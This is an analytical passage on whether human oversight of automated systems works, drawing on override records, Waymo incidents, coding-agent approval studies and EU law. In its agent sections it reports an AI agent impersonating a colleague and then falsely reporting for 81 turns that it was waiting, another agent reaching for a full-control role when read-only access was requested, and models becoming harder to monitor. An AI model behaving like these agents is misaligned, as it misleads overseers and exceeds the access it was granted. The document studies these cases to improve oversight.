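These researchers studied a handful of workplaces and did not choose them at random. Engelstad picked the pulp department partly because its managers and union leaders seemed capable and willing, so the results at Hunsfos show what job redesign can do under favorable conditions. Control rooms attract observers because most of the work happens in one place and involves much social interaction, according to the University of St Andrews' *Control Rooms*. The research may therefore make oversight look more sociable than it is for a person who works alone at night.

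Observers also see too few faults to calculate how often operators miss them. If a nuclear plant had one serious fault a year, the chance that it would happen during 88 hours of observation would be about 1 percent. The field studies can therefore describe how operators monitor a plant that is running normally, but not how well the same habits work in an emergency. Observers may also overlook small mistakes that everybody else in the room has missed.

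The findings also depend on what the observer considers important. Zuboff chose which remarks to quote from her many interviews, and readers cannot compare them with the ones she left out. To establish what her book claims, Burton-Jones had two assistants read and classify its contents for six months, then asked two more people to check the result, and still accepted that another reader might describe her theory differently.

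Video recordings let a second researcher watch the same glance and judge whether it was a warning, which field notes don't allow. Passi and Singh also concealed the identities of the laboratory and its staff, which protects people who talked openly about their failures but prevents anyone else from asking them what happened.

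## Records of deployed systems: how often people intervene and whether it helps

An observer who spends 88 hours in a control room may never see a serious fault. But many automated systems record their decisions and any changes people make to them, and these records can cover thousands of cases from ordinary working days. An obvious measure is the override rate, the share of the system's decisions that people replace with their own.

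### Why an override rate proves little

Suppose a benefits office uses a program to accept or refuse 1,000 applications, and the program gets 50 of them wrong. The staff override 30 of its decisions. Overriding a wrong decision removes an error and overriding a right one creates an error, so

errors left = the program's errors − right overrides + wrong overrides.

If 25 of the 30 overrides are right, 30 errors remain (50 − 25 + 5). If only 10 are right, the override rate is still 3 percent, but 60 errors remain (50 − 10 + 20), more than if the office had no reviewers.

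When there are only two possible answers and all errors are equally bad, the staff improve the results only if more than half of their overrides are right. That is hard to achieve when the program is usually right. If the program is wrong 5% of the time, staff who override 30 decisions at random will correct an average of 1.5 errors. Staff who correct 10 do almost seven times as well as chance, but they still make the results worse because they also reverse 20 correct decisions.

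The standard for an override is lower if the error it might correct is worse than the error it might cause. If refusing someone who is entitled to a benefit is four times as bad as paying someone who is not, overriding a refusal is worthwhile when the override has more than a one in five chance of being right.

To find out whether its staff help, the office has to establish the right answer in the cases they overrode. To estimate how many errors remain, it also has to check a sample of the cases they left unchanged. An override rate is easy to publish because it requires neither check, but it is hard to interpret without them.

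### Prisons, child welfare and bail

In Catalonia, prison staff use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. The estimate is used in decisions about leave and parole. The newspaper La Vanguardia reported in 2021 that staff disagreed with the tool in only 3.2 percent of cases. Staff may be rubber-stamping its results, but this rate doesn't capture all of their judgment, because they also assess the prisoner on the risk factors from which the tool calculates its result. They could change the result by changing an answer, and the records would not count that as a disagreement.

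Better evidence comes from a technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there who take calls about possible child abuse or neglect decide which ones to investigate, using a risk score that a program calculates from county records. For a time the program miscalculated some of its inputs and displayed wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) worked out the correct scores and compared them with the staff's decisions. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

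An override rate could not have shown this, because it counts overrides of right and wrong scores together. The staff had the caller's account as well as the score, and probably noticed when the two did not match. The study shows that their disagreements with the program were not random, but it doesn't show that their decisions were good overall.

American bail judges did much worse. They decide whether to release defendants before trial, and in some courts an algorithm recommends release or detention. Their decisions are hard to evaluate because a defendant in jail cannot miss a court date, so nobody learns whether detention was necessary. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, 2023) addresses this problem by using the roughly random assignment of cases to judges. If two judges receive similar defendants and one releases more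 of them, the extra releases give some idea of what the stricter judge's detainees would have done.

In the study, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked, while the weaker ones seemed to overreact to striking events.

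The two findings are compatible because the call staff were dealing with a program that had broken down, and someone with the caller's account could notice its errors. The judges' algorithm was working, so a successful override required information about the defendant that the algorithm lacked, and the judge had to give that information the right weight. A court could in principle reserve overrides for judges with a good record, but it would need many cases for each judge to tell skill from luck, and the law may require that the other judges also have the power to override.

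### Corrections on ordinary flights

Aviation has some of the best records of successful interventions, which accident reports leave out. Earlier work had found that pilots deal with an aircraft malfunction on about 20 percent of normal flights. *Human Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, by Jon Holbrook and colleagues at NASA (2019), applied this share to a decade of jet flights worldwide and estimated that pilots successfully managed about 157,000 malfunctions for every accident usually attributed to human error.

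This is a useful answer to anyone who concludes from accident reports that pilots are the weak point. But it doesn't show how many accidents pilots prevent, because many of the malfunctions they managed would have done no harm if ignored, and automation might have handled others. To estimate that number, we would need to know what would have happened without pilots, and there are no pilotless airline passenger flights to compare.

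The count also leaves out cases where a warning or an automatic protection saves a crew from its own mistake, but Holbrook and colleagues were not trying to decide between people and machines. They wanted the industry to study what people do on flights that go well, such as anticipating and preparing for problems, because an airline that studies only failures can train pilots to avoid errors without learning what pilots should keep doing.

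### Questions from driverless cars

Remote assistants for driverless cars mostly wait for a car to send them a question, such as whether an object is safe to drive over. In a blog post, a Waymo manager who used to fly Navy jets rejected a comparison with airline dispatchers because dispatchers follow a flight from beginning to end.

The assistants' answers can make things worse as well as better. The car in Austin that sent a query about a school bus had already correctly stopped, and the assistant's wrong answer set it moving again. By the standard used for the benefits office, this was a wrong override. The mistake may be partly excusable because, according to the NTSB, another car had just passed the bus, and six vehicles in all passed it during that stop.

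One wrong answer doesn't show how often remote staff are wrong unless we also know how many answers were right, and the companies publish neither number. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, all seven companies he asked refused to say how often their remote staff intervene. Koopman describes remote assistance sessions as frequent, and the public evidence is no more precise than that.

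The companies were more forthcoming about transmission delays. Most gave an average, ranging from about 100 to 300 milliseconds one way. Waymo reported 150 milliseconds for its American centers and 250 for those abroad. At 25 miles per hour, a car travels less than 3 meters in 250 milliseconds. That delay would matter a great deal to someone steering the car from an office, but it matters less to someone answering a question about a school bus, which takes a few seconds anyway. Delays become serious when a question has to wait until someone is free to answer it.

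The usual method of estimating how many machines one person can supervise gives Waymo's 70 people about 84 seconds an hour for each of its 3,000 cars, if the whole fleet is on the road. Whether that is enough depends on the number of requests, which the company withholds. The ratio may also be out of date. In February 2026, Waymo was providing about 400,000 rides a week across all its cities. By September, it was providing about 357,000 a week in California alone, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

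### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars can treat a junction with dark lights as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, but they sometimes send a remote assistant a request to confirm their choice. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that confirmation requests spiked. The staff fell behind, and cars waiting for an answer added to the traffic jams. Waymo then suspended its service and directed the cars to pull over.

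Simultaneous requests could have caused long delays even though the average workload was manageable. Suppose that all 7,000 crossings had needed an answer and that each answer took 30 seconds, which is a guess. That is about 58 hours of work, which 70 people (the staffing figure from two months later) could finish in less than an hour. But if 1,500 cars had requested help at the same moment, the same 70 people would have taken almost 11 minutes to reach the last one. When traffic lights are out across a city, a car stopped in a junction for that long badly disrupts traffic.

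The power cut also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The same event can therefore leave many cars needing help and make it harder for them to contact remote assistants. More staff would not have solved the connection problem, and they might not have cleared the streets quickly either, because some stalled robotaxis were blocking others. Stanford CIS, a center for internet law, pointed out that someone may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistants handle each car separately.

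SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, put the number of stalled robotaxis at over 1,500. That equals half of Waymo's fleet two months later, so the count may include some cars more than once. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. One robotaxi delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had led to the stalls. Waymo's hotline for emergency services was also slow, and the city once waited almost an hour for a response.

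Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when it had few cars. With a large fleet, the requests became a hazard because the cars waited for people who could not keep up. Waymo responded by giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions with fewer requests. It also set up a system for deciding which problems to deal with first. At a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives would not say how many remote staff it had for its fleet, although it had published the worldwide staffing figures two weeks earlier. They also would not say when it would have enough staff to respond faster.

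An assistant who answers one car at a time may see each incident as an isolated failure. Only someone with the records of many cars can see a pattern and stop the whole service. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that California regulators called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard" on freeways after repeated incidents in construction zones, and that the company paused freeway rides nationwide in November 2026.

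### Approving what an agent does

Programmers who use an AI agent may get so many requests that approval fatigue sets in. Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, told The Register in June 2026 that people who have to approve an agent's actions repeatedly start out well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job" (The Next Web, *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*).

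Brandwine was speaking from experience and gave no figures. Anthropic has published some for its coding agent, Claude Code, which originally asked the user's permission by default before it took an action such as running a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these requests but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for whole tasks.

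The company takes the 97 percent as a sign that many people click without reading. As with any override rate, the number alone can't establish that, because nearly all the commands may have been harmless. The contrast with plans is more suggestive, because it shows that the same group of users will push back when a question is worth their time, although they often reject a plan just to ask for a different one. By June 2026, 62 percent of users had at some point switched off permission requests or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off.

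To find out what people miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They knew the study was evaluating them but not what it was measuring. At some point in each session, the request on the screen showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it had no effect. Anthropic gave the same commands to a classifier, an AI program that decides which actions to allow and which to block. The published figures are enough to work out how the testers' decisions overlapped with the classifier's.

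| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, and the classifier caught 89 percent. The testers caught about 17 percent early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, which is the decline Brandwine described.

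The table also shows that a person would add little to the classifier. The testers blocked 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, but would have blocked about 16 if people and the classifier missed commands independently. The most likely reason is that commands that look harmless to one also tend to look harmless to the other.

The 13.6 percent figure may not apply to people at work, because the testers had no code of their own to lose. The comparison also included only dangerous commands, so it does not show how often the classifier blocks harmless ones, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. Anthropic also benefits if its agent runs longer without asking for permission. Even so, a difference this large is hard to explain away. People would have to be several times more careful at work to catch even half of the dangerous commands.

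Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of the sessions where users approved actions by hand and in 2.4 percent of those where the classifier decided. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own settings, an AI model graded the harm, and the safety system may flag the two kinds of session for different reasons. If it flags more harmless sessions of one kind, that kind will look safer.

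In August 2026, Anthropic made the classifier the default for most individual and small-team users. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking a person for approval, and the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. One command that the classifier stopped inside Anthropic suggests why it is useful to check each action, whether a person or a classifier does it. Someone had asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing records, and it tried to use a role with full control of the account, which would have looked ordinary to anyone who had forgotten the task.

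### Interrupting instead of approving

People who stop approving each action may still be watching. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users by experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and those with around 750 did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for new users. (A turn is the stretch of work between one message from the user and the agent's next stop.)

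Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every action to stepping in when something goes wrong. These users have moved from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop". That interpretation is reasonable, but interruptions would rise even if nobody paid more attention. Users who approve each action can correct the agent when it next asks for approval. Without those requests, they have to interrupt it to make the same correction. The figures also compare long-time users with new ones, and people who keep using the product may have been different from the start.

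In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17 percent). Another 7 percent came from users who had already received enough help to go on alone. So most logged interventions aren't made to prevent harm and are closer to the boiler operator's telephone calls to find out what the laundry needs.

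The agent also stops on its own, most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35 percent of its stops). On complex tasks it asks for clarification more often than users interrupt it. This is similar to Waymo's arrangement and has the same weakness, because the agent does not ask about mistakes it has not detected.

Among businesses that build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people had some part in 87 percent of the simplest actions but only 67 percent of the most complex ones. An AI model made these classifications from limited information, and some businesses may check the work later, where Anthropic cannot see it.

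### Reviewing agents' code

In many software projects, a person reviews an agent's work before it becomes part of the product. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least 10 changes proposed by AI agents to public software projects in 2025, 11,429 reviews in all. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1 percent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the later half, while the share in which the reviewer asked for changes fell. The average number of comments on the code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the last.

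Approvals of the agents' changes may have risen because reviewers checked less carefully or because the agents improved. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure code quality, but they give reasons to suspect the reviewers. Approval followed each reviewer's own experience more closely than the date, whereas an improvement in the agents should follow the date. In the same projects, approval of changes written by people fell over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The reviewers whose approvals rose most also had the largest drop in comments.

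The last of these reasons is weaker than it looks, because better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. Comments are also a rough measure of attention, since half of them are no longer than 11 words, according to *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a later analysis of the same data. Experience is hard to separate from the date, because everyone gains experience over time. Experienced reviewers may also have learned which tasks an agent does well and given it more of those.

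The records therefore fit the decline that Brandwine described but do not prove it. A project could settle the question for itself by having someone recheck a random sample of approved changes without knowing who approved them or when. More defects in the later approvals would mean that reviewers had become careless, while fewer would mean that they were right to approve more changes because the code had improved.

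### How much review is enough

A company that wants an agent to reach a certain standard of reliability can work out what its reviewers would have to achieve. Suppose that one of the agent's actions in 1,000 is harmful, and the company will accept one in 10,000. The rate of harm after review is

harm left = harm before review × (1 − share of harmful actions reviewed × share of those caught).

To cut harm by 90 percent, reviewers need the share of harmful actions they see, multiplied by the share of those they catch, to be at least 0.9. A reviewer who catches 95 percent of the harmful actions they see would have to see about 95 percent of them. If reviewers look at a random half of the agent's work, they cannot cut the harm by more than half, however careful they are.

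If reviewers caught 13.6 percent of problems, as Anthropic's testers did, reviewing every action would lower the rate only from 10 to about 8.6 in 10,000. Reaching the target would take 16 such reviewers for each action if they missed things independently, but people who look at the same screen do not.

Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 percent of the actions agents take through its models are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If those actions cause most of the serious harm, a person could review just those 8 in every 1,000 and have time to think about each. But it is hard to know in advance which actions they are, because a change to a file, for example, is reversible only until someone relies on it.

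Showing that the target has been met also takes a lot of work. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one action in 10,000 is harmful, someone has to examine about 30,000 randomly chosen actions thoroughly and find no harm in any of them. At two minutes each, that takes 1,000 hours. If the examiners miss harmful actions too, finding none is weaker evidence that the target has been met.

Reviewers also need to look early. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced the errors in 95 failed tasks by teams of AI agents. The typical error occurred in the first fifth of the task, and its effects showed only much later. In 72 percent of the failed tasks, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, but in most of these cases no agent acted on it.

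In one example, from a simulated software company, an agent was supposed to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Anyone who glanced at the record during those 22 minutes would have known something was wrong, but from the final report alone they would have learned only that Alex had not answered.

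A reviewer would not necessarily have caught 72 percent of the failures, because Wang and colleagues studied only runs that failed. Successful runs may contain just as many contradictory messages that did no harm. An AI model did the tracing, and the longest records were left out on the grounds that no person or model could read them in one pass. A person overseeing such a team would have to deal with those records too.

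Overseers may also lose a signal they rely on. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and a person or another program can check it for signs of trouble. In December 2026, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

### People and AI combined

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of MIT (2024), pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 to compare people and AI systems working together with each working alone. On average, the combinations did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses came in tasks where people had to make a decision, and the results were more favorable in tasks where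 they created something, such as a text.

The most useful finding is that adding the AI system tended to improve results where people outperformed it, while adding people tended to worsen results where the system outperformed them. Adding people can hurt because, as in the benefits office, a person who is less accurate than the program will often disagree with it when it is right. If the person makes the final decision, each of those disagreements creates an error.

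Those experiments predate agents that work for hours on their own, and AI systems have since overtaken people at many more tasks. If the pattern holds, giving a person the final say now makes the result worse in more jobs. Anthropic's newer experiment fits this pattern. If the testers had been able to overrule the classifier, and had approved the same commands as in the study, the number of dangerous commands stopped would have fallen from 937 to 143.

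But the outcome depends on how an employer combines the two. If either the person or the classifier can block a command, and neither can overrule the other, together they stop 943. The person then can't do harm by approving a command, only by blocking a useful one. Claude Code already works this way for one kind of action, sending private data outside the company. The classifier should never approve this, even if the user asks, and a user who insists has to leave that mode or run the command personally. An employer who worries about harmful actions should give people the power to stop a machine more freely than the power to overrule its refusals. Where a refusal can itself do harm, as in the benefits office, somebody has to be able to overrule it.

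### Why the field and the laboratory differ

In laboratory experiments, people with an automatic aid miss faults that they would have found without it. In records of deployed systems, pilots manage malfunctions every day, child-welfare staff resist faulty scores, and most judges would do better not to override the algorithm. These findings differ partly because researchers can count different things. Experimenters decide in advance which answers are wrong, so they can count exactly how many errors people missed, whereas records show what people did, and usually somebody has to infer whether they were right. The testers' failure to catch 86 percent of dangerous commands is therefore a measure of missed errors, but users' approval of 97 percent of requests is not, because users could have checked every request perfectly and still approved that many.

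People at work also often have information that the machine lacks, as the call staff in Pennsylvania did when they heard the caller's account. Participants in an experiment typically get the same information as the machine, or less, so they can contribute only attention. Extra information gives people at work an advantage, but they don't always use it well. The judges had the defendant in front of them, yet most of them used the extra information badly and may never have found out. A pilot who mishandles a malfunction usually learns of it within minutes, whereas a judge who detains someone unnecessarily gets no sign that it was a mistake. People can learn when to trust themselves over the machine if they see the results quickly.

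Participants in a study have to answer every approval request, but people at work change the arrangement they are given. Claude Code's users turned the requests off, wrote rules to avoid them, or started interrupting the system instead. An experiment on approvals may correctly measure how badly people do a task that many of them would abandon within a month.

Finally, whoever holds the records chooses which to publish. A laboratory may leave an uninteresting result unpublished, but a company can withhold the one number that would settle an argument, as all seven driverless car companies did. The fullest data on how people supervise agents come from a company that sells one. Its figures may be accurate, but the company still chooses which questions to ask of the data.

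Some of the strongest evidence comes from between the two settings. The fault in Allegheny County amounted to an accidental experiment on people doing their real jobs. Where decisions are minor and easy to reverse, an employer could run a deliberate experiment. It could let the machine's decision stand in a random tenth of the cases that a reviewer wants to override, then compare the outcomes with those of the overridden cases. That would show whether the overrides help, which an override rate can't show. It would be unethical to run this experiment on decisions about bail or children at risk, where the answer matters most.

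## Laws and court cases: who may decide and who is held responsible

A company can usually choose whether a person checks a program's minor decisions. When a decision could leave someone without a loan or a job, European law limits that choice. Some rules give the person affected a right to human involvement, and others set out what the overseer must be able to do.

### The right to have a person look again

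The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, has applied since 2018. *Article 22 Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them just as significantly. An organization may still make such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorizes it or the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A law that authorizes automated decisions must provide its own safeguards.

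The word "solely" gives organizations a reason to add a reviewer who does very little. A bank that has an employee approve every refusal can argue that Article 22 no longer applies, and a rejected applicant may then be worse off than if the bank had left the decision to the program. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in 2018 with guidelines under which a reviewer counts only if they have the authority and competence to change the decision.

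Courts have also looked at what the reviewers actually did. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts for suspected fraud and argued that its staff had reviewed the decisions. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the staff's part in them was little more than symbolic. That December, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German agency whose credit scores banks use when deciding on loans. SCHUFA argued that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

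A low override rate could be useful evidence in court because the legal question is how heavily the reviewer relied on the program, whether or not the program was right. It is weak evidence of whether reviewers improve decisions.

In 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22. A draft that circulated among the member states in early 2026 appeared to drop the change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The member states have since agreed on a negotiating position for the wider reform, but talks cannot begin until the European Parliament has one too, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

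### What the AI Act asks of the overseer

While Article 22 gives a right to the person affected by a decision, the EU's AI Act of 2024 places duties on the companies that supply AI systems (providers) and the organizations that use them (deployers). It bans some practices, such as social scoring, and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include programs that assess job applicants or creditworthiness and AI used as a safety component in products such as lifts and medical devices.

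The official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. It lists five things the design must enable an overseer to do, and earlier evidence shows why each can be difficult.

| The overseer must be able to | Why this can be difficult |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies | Drivers on Volvo's test track knew that the car had limits, and 28 percent still hit the obstacle |
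| Remain aware of automation bias | Training people about this bias made them follow fewer wrong instructions but did not help them notice missing alerts |
| Interpret the output correctly | The Therac-25's screen showed almost no dose after a massive overdose |
| Decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output | Most bail judges' overrides were no better than random |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | An aircraft in flight has no safe state in which to stop |

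A provider can meet these requirements without the overseer ever catching an error, because its duty is only to make oversight possible. The requirement on automation bias is especially modest, since people can know about the bias and still have it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A radiologist with thirty scans left at the end of a shift is likely to rely on the program more than one with three left, and only the hospital can change that workload.

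A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people at a distance, such as face recognition cameras. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. Separate confirmation matters because Skitka's two-person crews missed as many problems as people working alone. If the second checker can see that the first has already confirmed the match, the extra check may add little. Police, migration, border and asylum authorities can be exempt if the double check is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law, although a false match in their work can have grave consequences.

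The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists deployers' own duties. They must assign oversight to people who have the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must also monitor the system, report serious incidents and keep its logs for at least six months. They must suspend its use if they have reason to think that, even when used as instructed, it may present a risk as the Act defines one. Employers must tell workers before using such a system in the workplace, and deployers must tell people when a system of the kind used in hiring or lending helps to make a decision about them.

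Support may be the most important item on that list. The operators in all five major accidents described earlier had the authority to intervene, but most lacked correct information or relevant practice. Article 26 does not define "support", so a deployer could read it as an hour's training or as enough staff to give each case proper attention.

### When the duties begin

None of these duties applies yet. Articles 14 and 26 were due to take effect for most high-risk uses in August 2026, but the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July. They will apply from December 2, 2027, to uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The EU attributed the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*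 (2026) notes that the new dates will hold whether or not the standards are ready.

The rules will cover a system already in use on the starting date only if its design later changes significantly, so many older systems will be exempt. An employer could introduce a hiring program in November 2027 and run it unchanged for ten years without having to comply with either article. Public authorities and their providers, however, must make even older high-risk systems comply by August 2, 2030.

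Much of the evidence on operators comes from aviation, which the Act covers only indirectly. EU regulators must take the Act's requirements into account when they write aviation rules for AI safety components.

### Tests of whether oversight is real

Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee a system but does not state how to measure effectiveness. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sarah Sterz, Kevin Baum and colleagues (2024) proposed four conditions that an overseer must meet.

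| Condition | What it means | A case in which it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The overseer can change what the system does or what follows from it | Nobody can veto a car's emergency braking as it happens |
| Access to the relevant knowledge | The overseer can find out what they need to know about the system and the situation | FirstEnergy's operators did not know that their alarms had stopped |
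| Self-control | The overseer can decide on a course of action and carry it through, without being too tired or distracted | The Uber operator in Tempe was looking at a screen |
| Fitting intentions | The overseer wants to reduce the risks | Zuboff's bill collectors recorded work they had not done |

Passi and Singh's conditions for overseeing AI agents overlap with the first two, but Sterz and colleagues also consider the overseer's state of mind. This matters because an employer can undermine an overseer's intentions without changing the software. For example, a reviewer whose pay depends on the number of cases closed has a reason to approve them quickly.

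An overseer can meet all four conditions and still do harm. The bail judges had the power to override the algorithm and could learn about the defendant, and presumably most were alert and meant well. Yet most did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The conditions are therefore more useful for finding out why oversight fails than for proving that it works.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, judges oversight by its results. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines oversight as "meaningful" if a person's active involvement improves the system's decisions and is more than a formality, and as "effective" if it has a tangible positive effect on outcomes, for example by preventing harm. The EDPS also recommends that where people rely heavily on a program's recommendations, organizations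 treat the program as if it were making the decisions itself. Organizations would then gain no advantage from adding a reviewer who only signs off. However, the EDPS states that its guidance is not a legal interpretation, so a court need not follow it.

A framework that grew out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German center for computer science, also judges oversight by whether harm becomes less likely or less severe. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, its developers distinguish three levels of success, each harder to reach than the one before:

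- **Handover.** The person can take over when the system fails or reaches its limits.
- **Error detection.** The person can recognize wrong behavior and decide whether to override it.
- **Synergy.** The person corrects the system's errors and leaves its good decisions alone, to the point where the two together do better than either would alone.

Few arrangements would reach the third level, synergy, since in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, humans and systems together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. A law requiring synergy would rule out much of the oversight that now exists, while a law requiring only some reduction in harm would allow a reviewer who catches one error in a hundred. The Dagstuhl definition requires "sufficiently mitigating risks", so somebody must decide how much is sufficient for each use.

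### Control and oversight

Laws and companies often use "control" and "oversight" interchangeably. Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that the two are different activities. Control is operational and takes place before or while a system runs, as when an engineer limits what it can do or an operator changes its output. Oversight is a wider supervisory task that includes setting policy, reviewing what the system has done and making sure failures lead to changes. An operator in the boiler room who lowers a set point exercises control, while a hospital committee that reviews last month's alarms exercises oversight.

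The committee can prevent the next failure only if someone acts on its findings. Manheim and Homewood therefore hold that any oversight meant to prevent harm ultimately needs control.

The boundary between oversight and control is partly a choice about what to count as part of the system. A factory inspector who rejects faulty products could be overseeing an automated line from outside, or could be one of the controls in a larger system that includes both the line and the inspector. Watching a system live and stepping in combines oversight and control, and Manheim and Homewood call this "active oversight". The operator of forty boiler controllers may move between the two several times a minute.

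The distinction is most useful where nobody can intervene in time. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a car's fuel injection, which works too fast for a person to supervise. They also consider live oversight of AI-written changes to complex software meaningless, because often even the software's developers do not understand a change's effects. That seems too strong for small changes with obvious effects, but where it holds, a stop button offers little protection. The provider has to limit beforehand what the system can do, and someone has to review the results afterward.

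### Whether oversight rules excuse bad systems

Ben Green, who researches government algorithms, thinks laws requiring human oversight can do harm. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies. According to Chiodo and colleagues, some of these policies restrict decisions made solely by machine, some emphasize the official's discretion, and others require meaningful human input.

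Green first objects that people mostly cannot do the oversight these policies require. The findings on bail judges support him, as do those on testers who approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown. But child-welfare staff in Allegheny County were less likely to follow the program's scores when the scores were wrong, so Green's claim is too broad as a rule about what people can do. His argument depends only on the weaker claim that nobody should assume oversight works without evidence, which the mixed results support.

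His second objection is that requiring oversight makes a flawed system look acceptable. An agency that faces complaints about a program can answer that an official makes every decision, and the company that sold it can answer that the program only gives advice. The official, who may have had two minutes for the case, then takes the blame.

The EDPS describes how England's exam regulator used an algorithm to standardize students' grades in 2020. About 40 percent of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An external advisory group provided some supervision, but it had no power to change how the regulator used the algorithm.

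Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one for the decision at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the plan and decide whether to approve it. Green calls this institutional oversight because it makes the agency responsible for showing that the arrangement is sound, instead of relying on each official to correct its failures case by case.

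The benefits office could do such a test with old applications whose correct outcomes it knows. It would count how many of the program's errors the staff corrected and how many of its correct decisions they wrongly changed. A good result would be encouraging but not conclusive, because staff who know they are being tested may check more carefully than they will after three years of routine. The office would have to repeat the test, preferably without telling the staff which cases are tests. It should also measure how well the staff decide without the program, since a flawed program may still be better than what it replaces.

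Supporters of a legal duty can reply that it requires more than a person in front of a screen. Under Article 26, somebody has to hire and train overseers, keep logs and tell people when an AI system helped decide their case. Article 22 can then give those people a way to contest the result. The Uber drivers could go to court because their legal rights depended on whether a person had really reviewed their cases, and the judges found out how little the staff had done.

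These benefits can exist even if overseers miss most errors. Suppose the benefits office wrongly refuses 50 people and its staff correct 10 of those refusals. If a quarter of the remaining 40 people appeal and win, the appeals correct another 10. But appeals help only people who know their rights and have the energy to use them. Deployers must also keep their logs for only six months, and a lawsuit may start after that.

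The reply answers part of Green's objection. It shows that notices, records and appeals are worth requiring, but a law could require them without assuming that an official will catch the program's mistakes. When a law relies on the official to do so, Green's demand for evidence is reasonable. The AI Act requires deployers to have trained staff and keep records, but Articles 14 and 26 do not require them to show how many errors those staff catch.

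### The moral crumple zone

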